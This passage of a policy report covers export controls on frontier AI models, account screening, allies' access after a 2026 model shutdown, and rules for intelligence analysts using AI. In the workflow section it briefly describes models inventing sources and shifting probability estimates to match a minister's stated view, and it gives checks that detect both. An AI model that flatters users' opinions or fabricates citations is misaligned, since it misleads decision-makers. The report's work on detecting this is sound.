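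The United States has previously restricted a widely useful technology for the sake of intelligence. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, which makes intercepted messages much less useful. In the early 1990s, U.S. export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), products with 40-bit keys could generally move to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list.

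A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer testing a billion a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and far longer than the age of the universe for a 128-bit key. Netscape produced a strong edition of its early web browser for Americans and a 40-bit edition for everyone else, but many Americans used the weak one because it was easier to get.

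The government also tried to keep its access to strongly encrypted data through key escrow, under which a certified third party would hold a copy of every key. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* recounts that objections over privacy, security and cost had defeated the idea by 1997. The government then loosened its export controls in stages, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes. It eased the rules on 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999, it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most users outside "terrorist countries" after a technical review, and it issued new regulations in January 2000.

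The controls kept strong encryption out of many American products sold abroad, but did not keep knowledge of it from spreading. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes them as increasingly ineffective at containing that knowledge by the early 1990s. Lifting them also did less harm at first than intelligence officials had feared. The Cipher Brief judges that the loss to intelligence collection was minimal because few people used encryption, which was expensive, awkward and slow.

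Frontier models differ from encryption software in ways that make them easier to control. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook, while few organisations can train a frontier model, and a developer can cut off access to a hosted model within hours. Published weights, however, are much more like encryption software. A model that developers restrict for everyone because they cannot tell foreign users from domestic ones is a modern counterpart to browsers with weak encryption.

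The controls also led to a constitutional case. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a student at Berkeley. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a licence to publish the code violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the court never gave a final answer in that case on when code counts as speech.

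### Screening a million accounts

A developer may screen for suspicious accounts to avoid broad bans, but most of the flagged accounts would be innocent, as with the larger service described earlier. Suppose the developer has a million foreign accounts, 100 of which serve intelligence agencies, and the screen catches 90% of those. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag 90 intelligence users and about 10,000 innocent ones. One person would need about three years to check them all at half an hour each. Cutting the wrong flags to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 11,000.

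A second check helps more. The last row of the table shows the results if a human reviewer keeps 90% of the true hits and 5% of the false flags.

| Screen | Intelligence accounts found | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1%, then a human review | 81 | 50 | 62% |

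Researchers would be wrongly flagged more often than other users. Suppose 5,000 of the accounts belong to scholars and journalists who study foreign armed forces and economies. A screen for those subjects might wrongly flag 30% of them, or 1,500 people, and 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000. Researchers would then make up 60% of the false flags but only 0.5% of the accounts. A human reviewer might repeat the mistake, since a historian's questions about blockades would look about as suspicious on a second reading.

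A flag on an account should start an inquiry while the account stays open, perhaps with a limit on very large requests. Immediate closure makes sense only when there is other evidence, such as payment details shared with a known front company.

### Comparing the protections

Every protection for researchers also gives an intelligence service some way through.

| Protection | What it saves | What it can leak |
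|---|---|---|
| Exemption for research | Publication and open collaboration | Private work for an intelligence service alongside a public project |
| Trusted access for vetted researchers | Use of the most dangerous abilities for legitimate work | Shared accounts, or results passed to others |
| Licence for an institution | Access for whole teams, including foreign members | An insider who also works for an intelligence service |
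| Deadline with default approval | Project schedules | Applications that nobody had time to read |
| Expiry date | Work that an outdated restriction would hold up | Abilities still worth protecting on the day |
| First Amendment safeguards | Publication of code and weights | Published weights, permanently |

Exemptions work best when they depend on publication. Intelligence services seldom publish their assessments, so this condition excludes most of their work without requiring anyone to judge researchers' motives. A laboratory could still publish a general method and quietly deliver a forecast to a military customer. The exemption should therefore cover only the published work, and the private contract should remain subject to the ordinary rules on intelligence users. Governments could also extend the exemption to the use of hosted models, which the present exclusion does not cover.

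Trusted access suits abilities that few people need, such as breaking into hardened networks. Using it for document analysis would mean vetting thousands of historians and economists. A developer that chooses who may study its models also has a conflict of interest, because it could refuse its critics. A research funding agency could choose these researchers instead, with the developer allowed to object only on stated security grounds.

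An institutional licence is the better choice for most universities. The university would know its own staff and keep the records, and foreign members could work with everyone else, as the June exemption allowed at approved companies. Large universities with compliance offices would find this easier than small colleges, so small colleges should be able to share a licence. Many of Xie and colleagues' respondents feared making mistakes on forms, so the licence should make the institution responsible for the paperwork and let people correct honest errors without penalty.

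If an office receives 1,000 applications a month and can examine 600, approving applications by default when the deadline passes lets 400 through unread every month. Without default approval, the backlog reaches 4,800 after a year. Default approval is reasonable for a hosted model, because officials can withdraw access later, but it is a bad idea for a transfer of closed weights, which nobody can reverse.

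The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also proposes a 30-day limit on emergency orders, renewable only with new evidence. An order would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. These limits are sensible, but the June shutdown ended after 19 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The council's proposals for public criteria and a notice period would have helped researchers more. Even a few days' notice would have let laboratories finish their experiments. But it would also give a rival those days to use the model as heavily as it could.

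Legal protection for publishing weights is less certain. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests what these protections might be. The Supreme Court required the censor to carry the burden of proof, act within a short fixed time and allow a prompt decision by a court. Applied to weights, these rules would make officials justify stopping a university from releasing a small research model. They would not give anyone a right to use a company's closed model, so they would not help the researchers who lost access to Fable 5.

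### Signs that rules are choking research

Enrolment responds quickly because students can choose another country before a rule has affected any papers. AAU, an association of American research universities, reports that new international enrolment fell by 17% in 2025–26 and graduate enrolment by 12%. It blames immigration policy, hostile rhetoric and cuts to research funding. To isolate the effect of an AI rule, a government would have to compare fields that depend heavily on frontier models with fields that do not.

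Joint papers respond more slowly, and the choice of measure matters. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* found that the share of NIH-funded papers with foreign co-authors rose to 34.1% in 2018 and fell to 31.9% in 2023. The number of such papers fell by 27.8% between 2021 and 2023, but this exaggerates the change because the total number of NIH-funded papers was also falling. The overall share includes papers with only foreign authors, which became more common between 2018 and 2023, while the share written by Americans and foreigners together fell from 29.5% to 27.4%. The share written together is the figure to watch for damage to collaboration.

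Researchers who stay may avoid sensitive subjects. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those cited in the scientist's earlier ones. The same method could show whether people who lose access to a model abandon the questions they were using it to study.

Licensing offices and developers hold the most direct evidence of how controls affect civilian research. They could publish the median wait for a decision, refusals by field and nationality, and the share of flagged accounts that belong to universities. A high rate of successful appeals, or a growing number of applicants who give up before getting an answer, would suggest that a screen or an official is rejecting too many legitimate users. For independent study of models, two useful measures are how soon after a model's release the first outside tests appear and whether researchers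 abroad publish theirs much later than Americans do.

These figures need a baseline from before officials announce the rule, because Flynn and colleagues found that behaviour changed ahead of formal policy. An anonymous yearly survey of randomly chosen grant-holders would also help. It would reach people who never complain and avoid the volunteer bias in Xie and colleagues' survey.

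## Keeping allies supplied and informed

An allied intelligence service that loses access to a model during a crisis may not be able to wait three weeks for access to return, as a foreign university usually can, and its partners would then lose its analysis too. The United States shares intelligence most closely with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in a partnership known as the Five Eyes, and some of the intelligence American leaders read depends on those countries' work.

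Allies can also supply what the United States withholds. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography, which prints the circuits on advanced chips. According to National Law Review, France's Mistral is the only developer outside the United States and China that observers consistently describe as near the frontier. Controls on a rival therefore need allies' cooperation, and allies may expect access in return. In late June 2026, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while Washington was still blocking their access to the best American models. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes an executive at the Canadian developer Cohere as saying governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

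### Three tiers of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave every country a published status. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, 18 close allies received preferential access, countries under an American arms embargo faced almost total restriction, and the rest could import only a limited amount of computing power. Officials would by default have denied requests to export the weights of advanced closed models to countries outside a short list of allies.

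Allies in the middle tier, which included Poland, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore, objected strongly. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the favoured 18, and the European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The tiers also suited intelligence work poorly. Poland, a NATO member, watches Russia closely and shares what it learns with the alliance, yet it would have had less access to American AI than Ireland, which is not in NATO.

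Washington never enforced the rule. Its tiers at least told each government where it stood, which no ally knew in June 2026.

### What the June shutdown did to allies

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June made no exception for allies. *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and Australia. They worked in sectors such as energy, water and health, and wanted to use the model to find flaws in their computer systems. Ya Libnan, however, describes the 150 as a planned expansion. Since the model had been out for only a few days, many had probably barely started using it.

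Companies that used the models through a large cloud platform lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier, so having a second cloud provider did not help customers. Some businesses had built the models into daily operations and had to stop in the middle of a task, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. The known losses were in commerce and cyber defence, and no ally has publicly reported damage to its intelligence analysis.

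G7 leaders met at Évian in France three days after the order. According to National Law Review, President Macron told them that Washington's power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models. He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He asked for governments' security agencies to cooperate, and promised more money for French AI in case that cooperation failed.

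Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which could admit countries or individual companies. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that nothing binding came of it. Clubic notes that Washington would have decided who was a trusted partner and could have withdrawn the status on its own. Such a scheme would have restored access without resolving Macron's complaint.

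Britain did no better than the others. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that White House officials signalled there was "zero chance" of a British exemption. It is unclear whether Britain had asked for one. The New York Post reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had, but vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* adds that his spokesperson denied it to Politico.

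### Britain's access through its testing institute

Britain gets access to unreleased American models mainly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests them under voluntary arrangements with developers. This testing does not give intelligence analysts the right to use the models, but it helps their agencies indirectly, because a government that has measured how often a model guesses or changes its answer can warn its analysts.

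The arrangement faltered in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, which excluded AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* relays a Financial Times report that British security officials feared this was the start of a trend. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent review of what losing access to frontier models would mean.

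Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official defended it by saying that "they're American companies" and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. A short delay for that purpose would be easy to justify, but the request apparently had no time limit.

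The White House dropped the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 1 December, AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a test that had taken five months to build. AISI had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the dispute seems to have disrupted its access to OpenAI's models less than its access to Anthropic's.

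Outsiders cannot tell whether the American testing framework, written under Executive Order 14409, allows developers to share models with other governments. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner listed sharing with foreign governments among the questions the framework left open. The October reversal shows that sharing with Britain is possible in practice. But this permission depends on officials who had asked for the opposite a few weeks earlier, and Canada and Japan cannot learn their own position from it.

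### How much independence a smaller state can afford

An ally that cannot rely on permission to use another country's frontier AI can try to become less dependent on it, but Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that training frontier models is out of reach for almost every state. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. On current trends, a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the cost of keeping up continues to rise.

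They argue that a state can still buy more modest kinds of control. The table lists each kind's rough cost and how it applies to intelligence analysis.

| What the state buys | Rough cost | Benefit to its analysts | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own computers, running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Secret files stay in the country and work continues if a foreign service stops | Imported chips and other countries' new models |
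| Legal control over data, with power to audit systems | Modest | Officials can check what a supplier sees | Suppliers that accept audits |
| Models adapted to national languages and subjects | Under $10 million each | Better reading of a neighbour's language or military terms | The developer of the underlying model |
| Testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Analysts know where a model is unreliable | Access to new closed models |

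Running an open-weight model domestically is the most valuable of these for intelligence analysis. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a fallback "a floor, not parity", mainly because open models still trail closed ones at cyber attack and defence, which matters less for analysis.

A government that has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, nearly twice the number of H100s needed just to hold it in memory. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to practise switching to the fallback model and to store its weights locally, because another government can close a download site as easily as a chat service. They also recommend having suppliers in both producer countries. That is sensible for a hospital or a bank, but Chinese models used on secret files must run from downloaded weights on isolated machines.

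Many "sovereign" projects are less independent than their name suggests. About 70% of those in a CNAS index have at least one foreign partner, usually American. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION also moved to a Qwen base, according to National Law Review. Britain's purchases have been narrower and would not replace an American frontier model. In December 2026, it awarded the first contracts in a £180 million programme to a company that will help the armed forces run AI and another that aims to make government computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

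### The lesson of Galileo

Satellite navigation shows what allies may do when they doubt a supplier's promises. For years, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing access was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, and the combined cost was tens of billions of dollars.

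They think promises about AI are even harder to believe, because an ally would have to trust both the government and the private companies that own the models, which answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

The comparison is a weaker guide to what allies should build. Galileo's satellites can do the same job for years, whereas a model that matched the frontier in June may be well behind it by the following spring. Europe could finish Galileo, but it would have to keep paying to stay at the frontier of AI. After another shutdown, allies are more likely to adopt more open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which would reduce Washington's influence without giving the allies a frontier developer.

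Duplication also has a benefit. A receiver that uses both GPS and Galileo can detect when one of them is wrong. Allied analysts with different models could check each other in a similar way.

### When allies agree because their models agree

Agreement among allied services reassures leaders, but it is strong evidence only if the services could have made different mistakes. This problem predates AI. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. His story also reached American and British analysts, so part of the apparent agreement came from a single source.

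A shared model can have the same effect. Imagine that a minister thinks it equally likely that a rival is or isn't preparing a blockade. Two allied services each get such questions right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. If one service reports preparations, the minister should put the probability at 80%. If both do and their errors are independent, the probability rises to:

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 ÷ 0.68 = 94%

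If both services simply repeat the same model's answer, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. Most real cases would fall in between. Let ρ be the correlation between the services' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The chance that both are right is then 0.64 + 0.16ρ, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. With ρ at 0.5, their agreement is worth:

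0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.12) = 86%

The difference grows with the number of allies. Agreement among five services would justify 99.9% confidence if they had reached their judgments independently, but still only 80% if they were all repeating one model's judgment.

Allies could measure how much their errors overlap without exchanging secrets. Each service would put the same 200 past questions, with known answers, to its own analysts and model. If each got 40 wrong and the errors were independent, both should be wrong on about eight. If both were wrong on 30, the correlation would be about 0.69, and the answers they agreed on would be right 83% of the time. Identical wording in two countries' reports would be a cruder warning sign.

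Allies that buy AI models from different companies may still get the same errors. Developers train on much of the same public text, distillation can copy one model's errors into another, and two national models may both be adaptations of Qwen. Even when allied intelligence services use the same model, their different human sources and intercepts may help them correct some of its errors, provided their analysts reach a first judgement before seeing their partner's.

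### Sharing prompts, logs and answers

A shared model makes joint work easier. A Canadian analyst can rerun an Australian colleague's prompt on the same version and check whether the answer is the same. If they used different models, a changed answer might reflect the evidence, the wording of the prompt or the model itself, and the analysts would have to work out which.

Secrecy makes the comparison even harder. Analysts can disguise the sources in a finished report, but the prompt behind it may contain a raw intercept or an agent's words. Prompt logs also reveal a service's concerns, which may include the ally requesting the logs. Services normally need the originator's permission before they pass information on, and one long prompt can mix material from a dozen originators. Sharing fine-tuned weights is also risky because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

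Allies could attach a short record to each shared assessment, listing the model and version, the types of source in the prompt, the number of runs and how much the answers varied. A partner could then judge whether it had reached the same conclusion independently, without seeing the underlying file. For the few questions that might lead to war, at least one ally should use a model built on a different base model, even if that slows the exchange.

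### Ways to secure an ally's supply

Each of the following arrangements protects allies against a different kind of loss.

| Arrangement | What the ally gains | How it can leak | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing exemption | Access continues when others lose it | A company in the ally's territory resells access | The supplying state revokes it during a dispute |
| Guaranteed notice | Time to finish urgent work and switch models | A rival hears of the coming restriction and uses the model heavily | Officials call every case an emergency |
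| Joint testing | Early knowledge of a model's abilities and faults | Attackers learn of weaknesses from the results | Developers or officials withhold new models |
| Model hosted in allied territory | Secret prompts stay in the country | Someone steals the weights | Updates stop and the copy ages |
| Common control list | A say in the rules, and fewer gaps for a rival to use | One member's company breaks the rules | Members cannot agree, or the list falls behind |

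Guaranteed notice is the least burdensome option for the supplying state. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice in June. An allied agency that needs two days to move its files to a fallback model would have lost those two days, but with 72 hours' notice it would have lost no time. The government has to guarantee the notice, because a developer cannot honour a notice clause in a contract when an export order forbids it.

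An exemption is worth more but easier to abuse. The accusations against Singapore's Megaspeed suggest that a business in a friendly country can give a rival access. An exemption for named allied agencies would give rivals less access than one for whole countries, but would exclude the universities and companies that suffered most in June.

For secret analysis, a hosted copy gives the best protection. An order like June's could stop new versions from arriving, but it might not stop a copy already running on an ally's isolated network. That would depend largely on who operates the copy, since American staff would have to obey an American order. Each extra site is also another target for thieves. The supplying state should therefore limit hosting to a few well-guarded networks, and the ally should keep an open-weight model ready in case updates stop.

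Common control lists have the longest history. During the Cold War, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) coordinated Western restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto an exception. Even so, in the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that, according to American officials, helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Under the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM in 1996, members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, but each member makes its own licensing decisions. Additions to the lists require consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block those aimed at it.

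A new list for AI would need a smaller group that excluded the rivals it was meant to restrain. The list could cover chips and closed weights, which resemble the machines and blueprints that COCOM controlled. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that hosted access fits less well because it is a continuing relationship, not an object that crosses a border. Members would also have to revise the list every few months, which would be hard for a group that requires unanimity.

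*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes tying allies more closely together. An international agency would inspect each country's regulation of frontier AI, only countries that passed could import the best chips, and the United States and its allies would eventually train frontier models in a joint project. Joint ownership would answer Macron's complaint better than a promise could, because no single member could easily switch the model off. But Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on increasing amounts of computing, and concedes that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case. The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations are evidence of such improvements. A joint project would also leave every member relying on the same model, so they would still need a different one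 to check it against.

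## Rules for a government's own analysts

Analysts with a secure supply of good models can still use them badly, and only their own government can set rules inside their agency. In the United States, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026. It rescinded President Biden's 2024 rules and gave officials three to four months to write most of the new ones.

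### What NSPM-11 orders

The memorandum groups its policy under four "pillars". Adoption means removing barriers and giving staff the most advanced models without delay. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from several suppliers, and building systems in-house where those do not suit the work. Assurance means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that suppliers must not be able to switch them off. Accountability means that agencies must not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and that commanders and agency heads are answerable.

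None of the pillars deals specifically with intelligence analysis. The memorandum defines reliability, for instance, as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". That definition works for a translation tool, but someone still has to decide what "as required" means for a judgement about a rival's intentions.

Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a plan for computing facilities that includes an AI test range. They had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods, develop a training curriculum and speed up purchasing. Agencies must then update their own policies to match and review them every year.

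Both dates have passed, and neither the governance policy nor the testing methods appear to be public. Officials may still have finished them, since the memorandum calls for publishing the testing methods only "where appropriate". In August, ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* (2026) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 agencies, was still working on its AI policy framework.

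The Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence staff, revised its AI directive in September. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including a prohibition, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date.

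### What the 2024 rules required

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Most of NSM-25's detailed rules were in a companion White House framework issued the same day. The framework prohibited agencies from distributing analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warning readers. It also classed using AI alone to produce finished analysis as "high-impact".

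Before any high-impact use, an agency had to weigh the risks against the benefits and test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate it. The agency had to train users and guard against automation bias. A waiver could last up to a year before renewal, and the department head and the national security adviser had to be notified of it within three days. Departments had to list their high-impact uses every year and publish the number of waivers.

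NSPM-11 calls for testing and human accountability, but it contains no warning requirement, list of high-impact uses or limit on waivers. The officials writing the new governance policy could restore much of what is missing, because the memorandum directs them to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate.

Under the old framework, an analyst who changed a few sentences in a model's draft could argue that the report was no longer based "solely" on AI, so readers would get no warning. A better rule would require a short statement of what the model did, such as finding sources, drafting or estimating a probability.

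### What still binds the agencies

NSPM-11 also rescinded guidance "associated" with NSM-25, which leaves the status of ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) unclear. This directive makes staff accountable for analysis they produce with AI. Recipients must be told when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. Agencies must audit their AI and enter each model in a central register. The directive's risk rules incorporate the 2024 framework, so those rules have lost their basis. The rest probably stands until ODNI changes it, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to update existing policies after the new guidance arrives.

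Some of the rules are set by statute, so a president cannot rescind them by memorandum. *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, a provision of the U.S. Code, requires the director to set policies for monitoring models, retiring those that perform badly and giving auditors the documents they need. In December 2025 Congress added requirements that agency heads track how well their AI performs and that the intelligence community's chief AI officer set testing standards in proportion to risk. Congress specified that these additions do not authorise officials to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". The statute's examples for testing are translation and recognising objects in images, which are much easier to score than a political forecast.

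### Supporters and critics

The White House's *Fact Sheet* argues that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, defends Trump's memorandum more fully in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, with agencies that cannot build frontier models learning to trust them through their own testing, monitoring and contracts.

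Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum continues more of NSM-25 than it changes, and he approves of keeping humans accountable. But he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry the policy out. The privacy group EPIC is more critical. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it objects that the memorandum offers no concrete method for protecting rights, and that it refers to the civil liberties of "American citizens" although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country.

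EPIC's objections matter most for surveillance at home. For assessments of foreign states, losing the required warning and the independent evaluation is more serious. CIA director John Ratcliffe has promised to take "smart risks" and then "course correct", as DiMolfetta reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026). That is a reasonable way to adopt a new tool, but only if the agency keeps records that would reveal its mistakes.

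### Where other laws stop

The AI Act exempts national security uses because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The exemption applies no matter who uses the system, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. If the service lends the same system to the police for criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A state that relies on this exclusion can avoid the convention's oversight requirements.

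European human rights law still applies to some of the work. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required safeguards at every stage of bulk interception, including when analysts examine the messages. The ruling protects the people whose messages an agency reads, but not a foreign government whose intentions the agency misjudges.

China's public rules contain even less about its own intelligence agencies. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a tool that the armed forces use internally. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires intelligence officers to respect people's rights and stay within their powers, but it does not mention AI. Chinese agencies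 may have internal standards for using models in analysis, but none is publicly known.

### One assessment, step by step

American analysts already work under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which ODNI issued in its current form in 2015. It requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of "tradecraft", or analytic method, including requirements to describe the quality of sources, separate evidence from assumptions, explain uncertainty and consider alternatives. These standards apply to the finished report, whether a person or a model drafted it. An agency could apply them as follows to the minister's earlier question about a naval blockade within three months.

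The analyst writes the question in neutral words and records a first estimate before consulting the model. The model then searches the file and links every factual claim to a numbered report. Software can catch invented sources by checking that each report number is in a database, and it can confirm that the report contains the quoted words, but a person has to check that the report supports the claim. Double counting is harder to notice than an invented source. If an intercept is in the file twice, once as the original and once in another agency's AI summary, the model may treat it as two sources. Two reports with the same unusual spelling or the same wrong date probably have one origin.

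Analysts who draft with AI could borrow a rule from the Pentagon's software developers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains that code written by AI counts as "unverified input", which developers must review as rigorously as code written by hand. The analyst should also adapt Allen and Peterson's test of slanted prompts by asking the model for the probability of a blockade three times, first with a neutral prompt, then with one adding that the minister expects a blockade, and then with one adding that the minister doubts it. If the model answers 40%, 65% and 20%, its estimate is shifting with the minister's opinion, and the analyst should not use it.

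Teams of AI agents need further checks because one agent may pass on a guess that the next treats as fact. According to ExecutiveGov, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief AI officer told a trade audience that how agents should interact is a "tradecraft" matter that needs more work.

Next, a second analyst answers the question from the same sources without seeing the draft, and uses a different model or none. A senior reviewer then compares the two answers. Reviewers need checking as well. If one draft in ten contains a serious error, the chance that 50 drafts in a row contain none is:

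0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

A reviewer who has approved 50 drafts in a row has almost certainly missed an error. Supervisors can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting some in a few drafts and counting how many they catch. Any planted errors that remain are removed before the reports go out.

The analyst then has to state in the report how likely a blockade is. ICD 203 gives each probability term a range: "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, and "likely" 55% to 80%. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, and under the directive analysts must state it in a separate sentence from the probability. The analyst might write that a blockade is unlikely, and then that confidence is low because nobody has photographed the northern fuel depot for nine days.

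Repeating a prompt is only a limited check on a model's estimate. Five answers spread between 30% and 70% show that the model is unstable, but five answers of 35% may all depend on one doubtful intercept. If an office expresses high confidence as often with little evidence as with a lot, its analysts are probably copying the model's tone.

An analyst who disagrees with a report's conclusion should be able to record the disagreement in the report, with reasons. In the American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to acquire nuclear weapons. The majority wrongly thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme. A model that cuts a long assessment to one page can easily drop such a dissent, so someone should compare the dissents in the two versions. A steep fall in dissents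 after an agency adopts a model is also a warning sign. Asking the model to argue the other side is useful, but it does not replace a colleague who holds that view.

The log should record the model and version, the prompts, the sources, every run, the human edits and the person who approved the report. Discarded runs matter because an analyst could repeat a prompt until the answer suits the minister and save only that answer. Software should write the log automatically, since entries made after the report went out may be reconstructions. Access to the log has to be tightly restricted, because it can contain more secret material than the report. Under ICD 505, if a model might reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of all that data, so a harmless summary may be too secret for some of the people who need it.

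After three months, the agency scores the forecast. A single result proves little, so the analyst should also forecast smaller events, such as whether coast guard ships will leave port by a certain date. Suppose an office gives 70% to each of ten independent events and only five happen. An office whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time would see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time. If only 50 out of 100 such events happened, bad luck would be very unlikely to explain it.

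The agency should score the analyst's first estimate, the model's answer and the final report separately. If the final reports score no better than the first estimates, the model is not improving the forecasts, though it may still save time. If they score worse than the model alone, the analysts' changes are making the forecasts worse. An office that chooses afterwards which forecasts to score will look better than it is. The agency can detect this by comparing the number of forecasts logged with the number scored.

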